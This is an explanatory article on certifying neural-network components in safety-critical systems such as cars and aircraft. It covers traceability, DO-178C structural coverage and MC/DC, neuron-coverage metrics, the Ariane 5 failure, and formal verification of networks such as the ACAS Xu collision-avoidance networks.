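# Black-box and white-box components in safety-critical autonomous systems: what counts as verifiable and who decides

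## What makes a component a black box or a white box?

A safety-critical system, such as flight controls, car brakes, railway signals or factory robots, is one whose failure can injure people or do comparable harm. For decades engineers wrote the software in these systems by hand from written requirements, and assessors could check it line by line. Many newer systems also contain neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of numbers to example data. Engineers often call these networks "black boxes" and the older, checkable components "white boxes". Both terms have several meanings, and one meaning matters far more than the others for certification, an authorised body's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules.

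Take a car that contains one of each. A camera feeds a neural network that marks pedestrians in every image. Separately, a short program reads the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and applies the brakes when that distance falls below what the car needs to stop. For a speed *v*, a system delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 3 + 15 = 18 metres.

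The network is a *learned component*, meaning that training on data determined its behaviour and no engineer wrote that behaviour out. The braking program has *traceability*, meaning that documented links run in both directions between each requirement, the code that meets it and the tests that check it. An assessor can trace the term *v*²/(2*a*) to the requirement behind it.

*Verification* shows that a component meets its stated requirements, while *validation* checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Suppose the braking requirement assumes a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², which is reasonable for dry asphalt. On a wet road the tyres may provide only 4 m/s², and the car then needs about 31 metres to stop. The program would still pass verification because it brakes at 18 metres, as required, but the car would hit the obstacle, so the requirement fails validation. Harel, Marron and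 Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, point out that validation is hard in general because users may be unable to state some needs until they see a prototype that fails to meet them.

### Four meanings of "black box"

People call a component a black box because its supplier keeps the internals secret, because nobody can make sense of them, because nobody can trace the design to requirements, or because the output seems random.

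Of the things that make a component a black box, secrecy is the easiest to remove. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts proprietary models as black boxes, along with models too complicated for any human to understand. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A contract that gives the assessor access to the model removes the secrecy, and a carmaker that trains its own network already has that access.

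Once training ends and engineers freeze a neural network, it performs fixed arithmetic, so the belief that it behaves randomly is mostly mistaken. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and a stored constant and, in a common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The same image gives the same output, and a person with the weight file and enough time could redo the calculation on paper. However, some networks draw random numbers while they run, and parallel processors may add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits. Engineers can usually remove both effects.

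Neural networks probably seem random because nobody knows in advance which images they will get wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes machine learning as inherently statistical, in that even a network with no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to be right about new images. However, a frozen network that fails on a particular image will normally fail on it every time.

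According to the National Academies, researchers can easily see that a network extracts informative features from images, but they struggle to determine how it defines those features, so nobody can find gaps and errors by inspecting the internals. Better explanations would help with this, but they would not by themselves provide traceability. An engineer can already print every weight in the pedestrian network, but no requirement specifies that a particular weight should exist, or that it should be 0.031 rather than 0.029, and no test was written for it.

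For certification, it is useful to call a component a black box if engineers cannot trace its internal structure to requirements, even when they can read every parameter. A white-box component is simple and explicit enough that they can trace each part of its design to a requirement and check it.

"White-box" and "black-box" also describe testing methods, and testers can apply either method to either kind of component. In white-box testing, they use a program's internals to choose or judge tests, for instance by measuring how much of the code the tests have run (structural coverage). In black-box testing, they look only at inputs and outputs. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which similar driving networks disagree while trying to activate as many of their neurons as possible. This is white-box testing of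 black-box components, and it does not trace any of the networks' weights to a requirement.

### Where traceability breaks

In 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation, set up a joint committee on machine learning. The committee described the problem in a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and later summarised it for the US Federal Aviation Administration in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In *knowledge-based* engineering, people start from requirements and models, produce designs that others can explain and audit, and trace the source code to functional requirements. In *data-driven* engineering, a machine develops the low-level design from data, and people cannot directly understand that design or trace it to the functions the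 aircraft needs. The committee still holds that "once deployed, an ML model is software", which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

The committee's contrast concerns the link between design and requirement, but the requirement itself may not exist. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot". Read literally, that excludes a wheelchair user, a child on a scooter and someone who has fallen in the road. Engineers train on examples largely because they cannot write the specification.

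The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that the dataset must count as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki object to substituting a training set for a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is a finite list that may not be representative. The two positions are compatible. Examples can narrow down what "pedestrian" means, but an assessor still has nothing to check against when neither the written rules nor the examples settle a case.

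Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much verification and testing remains possible after each loss. They took the methods that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, recommends for software, and weighted each by the strength of the recommendation. If people can read the implementation but have no specification, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot read the implementation, the figures are 26 and 97 per cent. The scores are rough because they rest on judgements about which methods still apply, but they distinguish two problems that are both described as "black box". An unreadable component with a clear specification is hard to inspect but easy to test. A pedestrian detector is unreadable and also lacks a complete specification.

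### Components in between

Learned components are usually black boxes, but their size and form matter. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions whose thresholds come from data. If it has six branches, an engineer can read each one, write it down as a requirement if it makes sense, and verify it like any other rule. If it has ten thousand, an engineer can still read them, but nobody can say why each threshold is there. Lookup tables also become harder to explain as they grow. A very small network with two inputs is an odd case because engineers can plot its whole output as a surface and compare that with a requirement, even though the individual weights mean nothing on their own.

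No single person understands all of a hand-written program with several million lines of code. But people wrote those lines to meet requirements, so the code can still be traced to those requirements if the developers kept the records.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks designers give up on readable models too early. For high-stakes decisions, she wants models that people can interpret from the start instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Such an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with it 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell when. Her example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a label. For one picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially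 the same.

Rudin also disputes that a readable model must be less accurate. She reports that a learned list of three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

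The ethicist Alex London has defended opaque models in medicine. *The Deception of Certainty* recounts his observation that doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they worked, and says he trusts rigorously gathered results over theories that claim to explain them. *"Just" accuracy?* reports that London gives the most weight to accuracy backed by empirical evidence.

That reply applies only in part to vehicles. Researchers can count recoveries and side effects in a clinical trial. The worst failures in aviation should be so rare that no feasible trial would observe them, so safety judgments have to depend more on evidence about how a component works. Rudin's argument also has limits. It is strongest for structured data, such as tables of speeds and distances, and she accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. There she claims only that designers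 can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her advice therefore fits the braking decision well but helps less with detecting a person from raw pixels. Even an interpretable detector would lack a full specification of what a pedestrian is.

### Hybrid designs

If neither kind of component can do the whole job, the designer has to combine them. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, has argued for this over several years. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), he wrote that machine-learning techniques "do not lend themselves to behavioral modeling", meaning that engineers cannot describe the component's behaviour in a mathematical model and reason from that. A year later, he, Harel and Marron called for "hybrid" design, which trades off the trustworthiness of model-based parts, built from explicit rules and equations, against the performance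 of data-based ones.

Harel and colleagues give examples that divide the work by task. A network might read traffic signs while a written rule keeps the car below the known speed limit. Rules might be enough to hold a lane on a clean, well-marked highway, while a road covered in sand probably calls for learning. But then some component must determine whether the road is sandy, and they note that the designers must choose between rules and learning for that component too. Verifying a lane-keeping program is of little use if a learned classifier switches it on in the wrong conditions.

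The rival approach is end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands. According to *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025), this approach is appealing because it costs less to develop and avoids the risk that separately built modules will not work together. However, its behaviour is less predictable and harder to explain.

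Direct evidence for modular designs is modest. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared four end-to-end systems with existing results for four modular ones. Both groups failed in some critical scenarios. Two of the end-to-end systems drove off the road, while none of the modular ones did. All four end-to-end systems behaved abnormally in at least one context, compared with one of the modular systems. Eight systems are too few to settle whether modular designs are better, and a modular car can still have a learned detector that misses a pedestrian.

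It is also unclear which way industry is moving. The 2025 paper reported interest shifting towards end-to-end systems, whereas Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sees a gradual shift back to modular ones. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, complain that industry plugs learned subsystems into a model-based scaffold as black boxes and adds the assurance argument afterwards. Sifakis now expects that AI components will not reach the assurance of traditional critical systems. He suggests that using explicit knowledge might make up the difference, but this has not yet been shown to work. Modularity does at least allow a verified component to overrule a learned one during operation, which engineers call *runtime assurance*.

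### How much assurance, where, and by what argument

The evidence a component needs depends on the harm it could do. Regulated industries express this as an *assurance level*, a grade that follows from the severity of a failure and fixes how rigorous the development evidence must be. Aviation uses levels A to E. The top three usually go with these targets:

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Usual target per flight hour |
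|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |

One failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The targets apply to the failure of a whole aircraft function. Engineers can estimate how often hardware wears out, but a software error is there from the start, so aviation engineers assign code no failure rate and follow a stricter development process instead. The car industry uses the same approach with levels ASIL A to D, where, unlike in aviation, D is the strictest. Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

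Learned components are hard to place on these scales. The National Academies contrast an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on the ImageNet picture-recognition benchmark, with the failure rate of below 10⁻⁹ required of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts errors per image and the second concerns system failures. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame gets another frame a moment later, but successive frames look alike, so a miss tends to be repeated, and the gap remains very large. The SAE and EUROCAE committee's 2025 draft standard stops at level C.

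A level of assurance also holds only under stated conditions. The *operational design domain* lists the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system should work. For the example car, it might be dry urban roads in daylight, below 60 km/h. Excluding wet roads would avoid the braking program's problem there, as long as the car can tell when it has left the domain. The boundary is less clear for the network. The National Academies warn against trusting a learned model on inputs its training data doesn't cover, and add that coverage is hard to define for images because in raw pixels every image is far from every other. For example, "daylight" may include a low winter sun that was absent from the training images.

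A *safety case* combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the form Salay and Czarnecki describe, it lists the hazards, sets a safety goal for each, traces the goals through successive requirements, and ends with the results of verification and testing. That path is short for the braking program but not for a learned component. Borg and colleagues wrote a complete safety case for the pedestrian-recognition network in SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs in a simulator. The argument needed 34 separate pieces of evidence, even though they deliberately kept the operational design domain minimal.

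## Why do conventional software checks fail on a trained network?

DO-178C is the main software standard for civil aircraft. The US standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and EUROCAE issues the same text in Europe. Its checks are designed to catch the mistakes people make when they turn requirements into code. A trained network passes some of these checks too easily, and engineers cannot apply others to it.

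### What DO-178C requires

Developers begin with *high-level requirements*, which state what the software must do, and refine them into *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough to write code from. For the example car, a high-level requirement might be to brake when the nearest obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. The low-level requirements would give the formula, the values of *t* and *a*, and how often to repeat the calculation. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) note in *ML meets aerospace* that level D software may need assurance only for its high-level requirements, while level C and above need it for both.

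Traceability between requirements and code catches requirements that a programmer forgot to implement, as well as code that matches no requirement and may do something nobody asked for.

Testers then write tests from the requirements, using both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a negative distance. The expected result of each test also comes from the requirements, so a tester who never looks at the code cannot copy the programmer's mistake.

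*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that the requirements may not describe everything the code does, and that tests written from requirements cannot show that the code does nothing beyond them. Engineers therefore also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Engineers must then go back to the requirements rather than write a test just to run that code, because a tester who works from the code tends to accept whatever it does as correct.

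The tutorial covers DO-178B, the previous edition, but DO-178C keeps the same three grades of coverage:

- Level C requires *statement coverage*, in which the tests run every statement at least once.
- Level B adds *decision coverage*, in which every decision comes out both true and false.
- Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

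### Three tests for one rule

Suppose the braking program contains the rule "if too close AND not braking, then brake". It has two conditions, and MC/DC needs three tests:

| Test | Too close? | Not braking? | Correct result | A mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Brake | The programmer left out "not" |
| 2 | No | Yes | Do nothing | The programmer wrote "or" instead of "and" |
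| 3 | Yes | No | Do nothing | The programmer left out the braking check |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in distance, and their results differ, so the distance condition affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the braking condition.

The weaker measures would miss some of these mistakes. Test 1 alone runs every statement, but it would still pass if the programmer wrote "or". Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage, but they would not reveal a missing braking check.

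MC/DC is a compromise that avoids testing every combination of conditions. A decision with *n* conditions usually needs at least *n* + 1 tests under MC/DC, whereas trying every combination of *n* independent conditions takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, that is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests per second. Decisions this long are rare, but they do occur. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems, in which about four in five expressions had a single condition and two expressions had 36 or more.

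The compromise can miss errors. If the programmer had written "too close EQUALS not braking", the rule would pass all three tests but give the wrong answer when the obstacle is far away and the car is already braking. MC/DC also treats "too close" as a plain yes or no and does not check the formula behind it, so the requirement-based tests have to catch any error in *v*²/(2*a*).

### One test for a whole network

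A neural network consists almost entirely of formulas. The very small network below does a similar job at a fixed speed of 15 metres per second, where the stopping distance is 18 metres. The input *g* is the gap to the obstacle in metres, and the output runs from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking).

*h*₁ = max(0, 20 − *g*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 18 − *g*)

*h*₃ = max(0, 4 − *g*)

brake = 0.5*h*₁ − 0.5*h*₂ − 0.5*h*₃

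At 25 metres the output is 0, which is correct. At 10 metres it is 5 − 4 − 0 = 1, also correct. But at 2 metres it is 9 − 8 − 1 = 0, so the car does not brake. A network might learn something like this if its training data contained few obstacles at very short range.

The test at 10 metres runs all four lines, so statement coverage is 100 per cent. If the processor calculates "max" in a single instruction, the code contains no decisions, so decision coverage and MC/DC require no further tests. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, makes the same point about full-size networks: every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. All three work in the industry, for the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

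Suppose a programmer had written the same fault by hand, as "if the gap is below 4 metres, reduce braking". That line implements no requirement. If no requirement-based test used a gap below 4 metres, the coverage report would show that the line never ran, and someone would ask what it was for. In the network, the third line runs in every test, usually producing zero, so the report doesn't flag it. The coverage figure is accurate, but it no longer helps find behaviour that nobody asked for, which was the main reason for measuring coverage.

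### The remaining gaps

Specialists from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other organisations examined the wider problem in *AFE 87* (2020), a report for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI). A year later the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee published its statement of concerns, which, according to SAE International, reviewed whether existing software, hardware and system standards suit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it found many of the same gaps. The committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to fill them.

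Much of what the network should do is implicit in its data, so the data becomes part of the specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, add that the specification must also cover the training process. Luettig and colleagues suggest treating the data as the low-level requirements. Engineers would then have requirements to trace to, but human reviewers would struggle to check them. AVSI notes that input changes too slight for a person to see can make a network give the wrong answer, so a reviewer could approve a dataset without noticing the features that affect the network's output.

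AVSI's report also lists as a problem that the weights cannot be traced back to requirements. In the small network above, a reader can work out that *h*₃ reduces braking below 4 metres. With millions of weights that each affect many outputs, nobody can do this. The problem matters less at level D, where developers may not have to provide assurance below the high-level requirements.

One partial remedy is pruning, in which engineers delete the weights and neurons that contribute least to the output. According to AVSI, they can often remove more than 90 per cent of a network with little effect on performance. The report likens this to deleting dead code, meaning code that can never run. The comparison is loose because dead code has no effect on any input, while a weight that hardly matters on average may matter a great deal on a few rare inputs. The remaining weights still cannot be traced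 to a requirement.

Unintended behaviour is therefore harder to find than in conventional software, where engineers can at least look for it in untested code. AVSI gives the example of a military classifier that supposedly learned to tell sunny photographs from overcast ones instead of friendly tanks from enemy ones. The source it cites calls the story an urban legend, but the risk is real. A test set with the same flaw as the training set will not reveal that flaw, and no one writes a test for behaviour they have not thought of.

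The trained model can also differ from the one that flies. Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers, with software that may be unsuitable for aircraft, and then convert it to run on a smaller onboard processor. The conversion may store each weight with fewer digits. If the new format uses steps of 0.01, for example, weights of 0.031 and 0.029 both become 0.03. Most such changes are harmless, but some may alter the network's answer for an input near the boundary between two answers.

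This last gap is probably the easiest to manage, because conventional software has a similar one. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement may cover 75 per cent or less of the resulting machine code. At level A, engineers must do extra verification on any machine code they cannot trace to the source. With a network, engineers can run the trained and deployed versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. AVSI recommends keeping a separate dataset for testing the network on its final hardware. Such a comparison can show that the conversion preserved the network's behaviour, including any faults.

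### Counting neurons instead of lines

Code coverage is uninformative for networks, so *DeepXplore* introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In the example, a neuron is activated when its output is above zero.

In the small network, the test at 10 metres activates *h*₁ and *h*₂ but not *h*₃, so neuron coverage is 67 per cent. To activate *h*₃, a tester has to choose a gap below 4 metres. A gap of 2 metres would expose the fault, which is how the measure should work. But a gap of 3.9 metres also activates all three neurons, and most testers would accept its output of 0.95. They would then have complete coverage without having found the fault.

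Real networks have a similar problem. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) notes that a few inputs can maximise neuron coverage. Researchers responded with finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one family, which divides each neuron's range of values during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes stricter criteria, modelled on MC/DC, that check whether a change in one neuron changes another in a neighbouring layer.

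These measures have not predicted faults well. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated several coverage scores with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One measure, based on how far a test lies from the training data, had no statistically significant correlation with faults for any dataset or model in the study.

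The stricter approach did no better in a small experiment reported in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, with different proportions of adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network. A useful measure should score higher on sets with more of these images. An MC/DC-style measure tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment used one network and one type of attack, and adversarial images may not resemble the faults that matter on an aircraft. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) is less negative about these measures, but it notes that the most effective one may vary with the model and the task, which is little help to a standards committee that needs to specify a measure in advance.

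A better correlation would solve only part of the problem. When a line of code never runs, engineers can ask which requirement it serves, but an inactive neuron doesn't correspond to any requirement. Inputs generated to raise neuron coverage also have no known correct answer. DeepXplore compares the outputs of similar networks instead, but it misses any mistake they all share. AVSI describes another tool, DeepTest, which adds rain or fog to a road image and checks that the steering angle stays about the same. DeepTest found errors in driving networks, and it works because a person can write down the requirement that weather should not change the steering angle.

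### Traceable software can still be wrong

Traceability shows that code matches its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. The standard example is the maiden flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, then broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), says that the flight was normal for 36 seconds, until both inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, failed together.

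*The Ariane 5 Failure* explains that the software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was related to horizontal velocity, and it was too large because Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, whose requirements still governed this part of the software. The program did not handle that particular error, so the computer halted, as its requirements specified, just after the backup had halted too.

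The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the supplier was only following its specification, which required the processor to shut down after any detected exception. Shutting down might make sense for a random hardware fault, when a healthy backup can take over, but not for a design error that affects both units. Critics make a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software largely did what its specification required.

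Structural coverage would not have caught the conversion error either. A test with any ordinary velocity executes the conversion statement and gets the right result, just as a test with a gap of 10 metres does in the small network. Coverage can therefore miss errors in hand-written arithmetic as well as in learned arithmetic, although there is usually much less hand-written arithmetic and each formula has a stated purpose. A test using Ariane 5's own trajectory would have exposed the fault, and investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation.

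Ariane 5 also shows how traceable software helps after an accident. Investigators recovered both units, read their memories and found the exact operation that failed and the outdated requirement behind it. Engineers could then correct both. If a network had caused the loss, investigators could have replayed its calculations just as exactly, but they would have had no requirement to compare each step with. Engineers could have retrained the network with new examples, but they would then have had to check that retraining had not changed its behaviour elsewhere.

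### Do the standards reduce failures?

The best direct evidence on structural coverage comes from one small scientific satellite, HETE-2. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested about 6,000 lines of software that controlled its orientation. They first ran tests based on the specification, which found several errors, and then added the tests needed to reach MC/DC.

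The extra work found important errors that the earlier tests had missed. In one case, developers had changed the record of the solar panels' position from a single yes or no to a separate value for each of the four panels, but parts of the code still used the old format. As a result, the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's resistance to rotation when the panels were open. The effect was too small to notice in simulation, but the coverage analysis showed that one branch of the code never ran. In another added test, the program crashed when it handled a faulty magnetometer reading. Some of the code that had not run dealt with situations missing from the specification, so the analysis also helped to find gaps in the requirements.

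All this took about 40 per cent of the total testing time. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports survey results in which many aviation developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC not much harder to reach than decision coverage, but only 11 per cent of the decisions in their program had more than one condition. Decision coverage would also have caught the solar-panel error, though they attribute that to how the programmer happened to write the condition.

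Dupuy and Leveson warn that evidence from one program is not conclusive, and their study measured errors found before launch, not failures in service. There seems to be no published comparison of in-service failure rates between software developed to DO-178 and similar software developed without it. AVSI says existing methods have "proven to be very effective at limiting design errors" in conventional software, but gives no figures. Commercial aviation's safety record is consistent with that claim, but redundant equipment, maintenance and pilot training also contribute to the record, and nobody has isolated the effect of the software standard.

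The evidence indicates that these checks find real errors that other tests miss. It does not show how many accidents they prevent, so regulators have no measured benefit that substitute checks on learned components would have to match.

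## Can a trained network be proved to meet a requirement?

Formal verification means proving that a component meets a requirement instead of testing it on examples. For a neural network, engineers specify a set of allowed inputs and a property the output must have. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the output has this property for every input in the set. If the property fails for some input, the verifier can often return a *counterexample*, an input that violates it.

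Suppose the small braking network from the previous section must output at least 0.9 for every gap from 0 to 18 metres. In that range 20 − *g* and 18 − *g* are never negative, so only *h*₃ can switch on or off. From 4 metres upwards *h*₃ is zero and the output is exactly 1. Below 4 metres the output is *g*/2 − 1, which is less than 0.9 when the gap is under 3.8 metres. A verifier would return a counterexample, such as a gap of 2 metres, even if nobody had suspected a problem at short range.

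### Bounds and case splits

The next network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each take any value from 0 to 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The requirement is *y* ≤ 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does *h*₂. Adding the two maximums gives *y* ≤ 2, which is correct but too loose to show whether *y* can exceed 1.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between *h*₁ and *h*₂ and adds maximums that never occur together. *h*₁ reaches 1 only when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and *h*₂ is then 0.

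Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

Every allowed input falls into at least one of these cases, so *y* ≤ 1 everywhere and the requirement holds.

Within each case the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check, but the number of cases can be very large. A neuron of this type is either active, when it passes its sum on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Each neuron can therefore double the number of cases, so *n* neurons can give up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never both positive, so two cases were enough instead of four, but larger networks rarely simplify this much. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete,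 so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

In practice, better bounds make many of the splits unnecessary. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2, because the straight line lies on or above the bent one. Applying this to both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no separate cases. The best current verifiers carry linear bounds like these through every layer and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

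Another option is to split the inputs instead of the neurons. Plain interval arithmetic gives *y* ≤ 1.5 both when *x*₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and when it lies between 0.5 and 1. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but not for one that takes images, which have thousands.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks, and an array of 45 networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

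Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. According to Katz and colleagues, verifiers built for neural networks before Reluplex could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

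Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds. Reluplex writes the network as linear equations plus one max rule per neuron, and starts from values that may break some of the rules. It then fixes the broken rules one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only after repairing its rule five times. Splitting about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

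Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of them:

- Two properties state that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, taking about 11 minutes per network for one and 5 minutes for the other.
- Another concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower, for which the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold. Proofs took 2.7 hours on average for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.
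- The slowest completed proof, for one property of one network, took 50 hours. A different single-network property timed out.

The counterexamples were just as useful. After 11 hours, one search found an input on which a network did not match the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the developers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The fault was in the requirement, so the proof attempt also helped with validation.

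Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic and monitored the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. The proofs covered the advisories that the networks gave, but not whether an aircraft that followed them would avoid a collision. They also did not make the networks traceable or rule out unwanted behaviour in situations that the ten properties did not cover.

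### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools.

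ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests. The 2026 set had 186 problems from the original ten properties, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Some of the improvement since 2017 probably comes from hardware, because PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

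The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. A selection of its results shows how uneven the difficulty is:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | Suitable advisory in a stated region | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
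| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the competition was therefore about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved every property set for it. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the allowed set of inputs than on the network's size. If an image changes only slightly, most neurons stay in one state and need no split. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more neurons that could be in either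 state, which makes the same property harder to prove. Vision transformers are also hard to verify, because they contain more complicated operations than the max rule.

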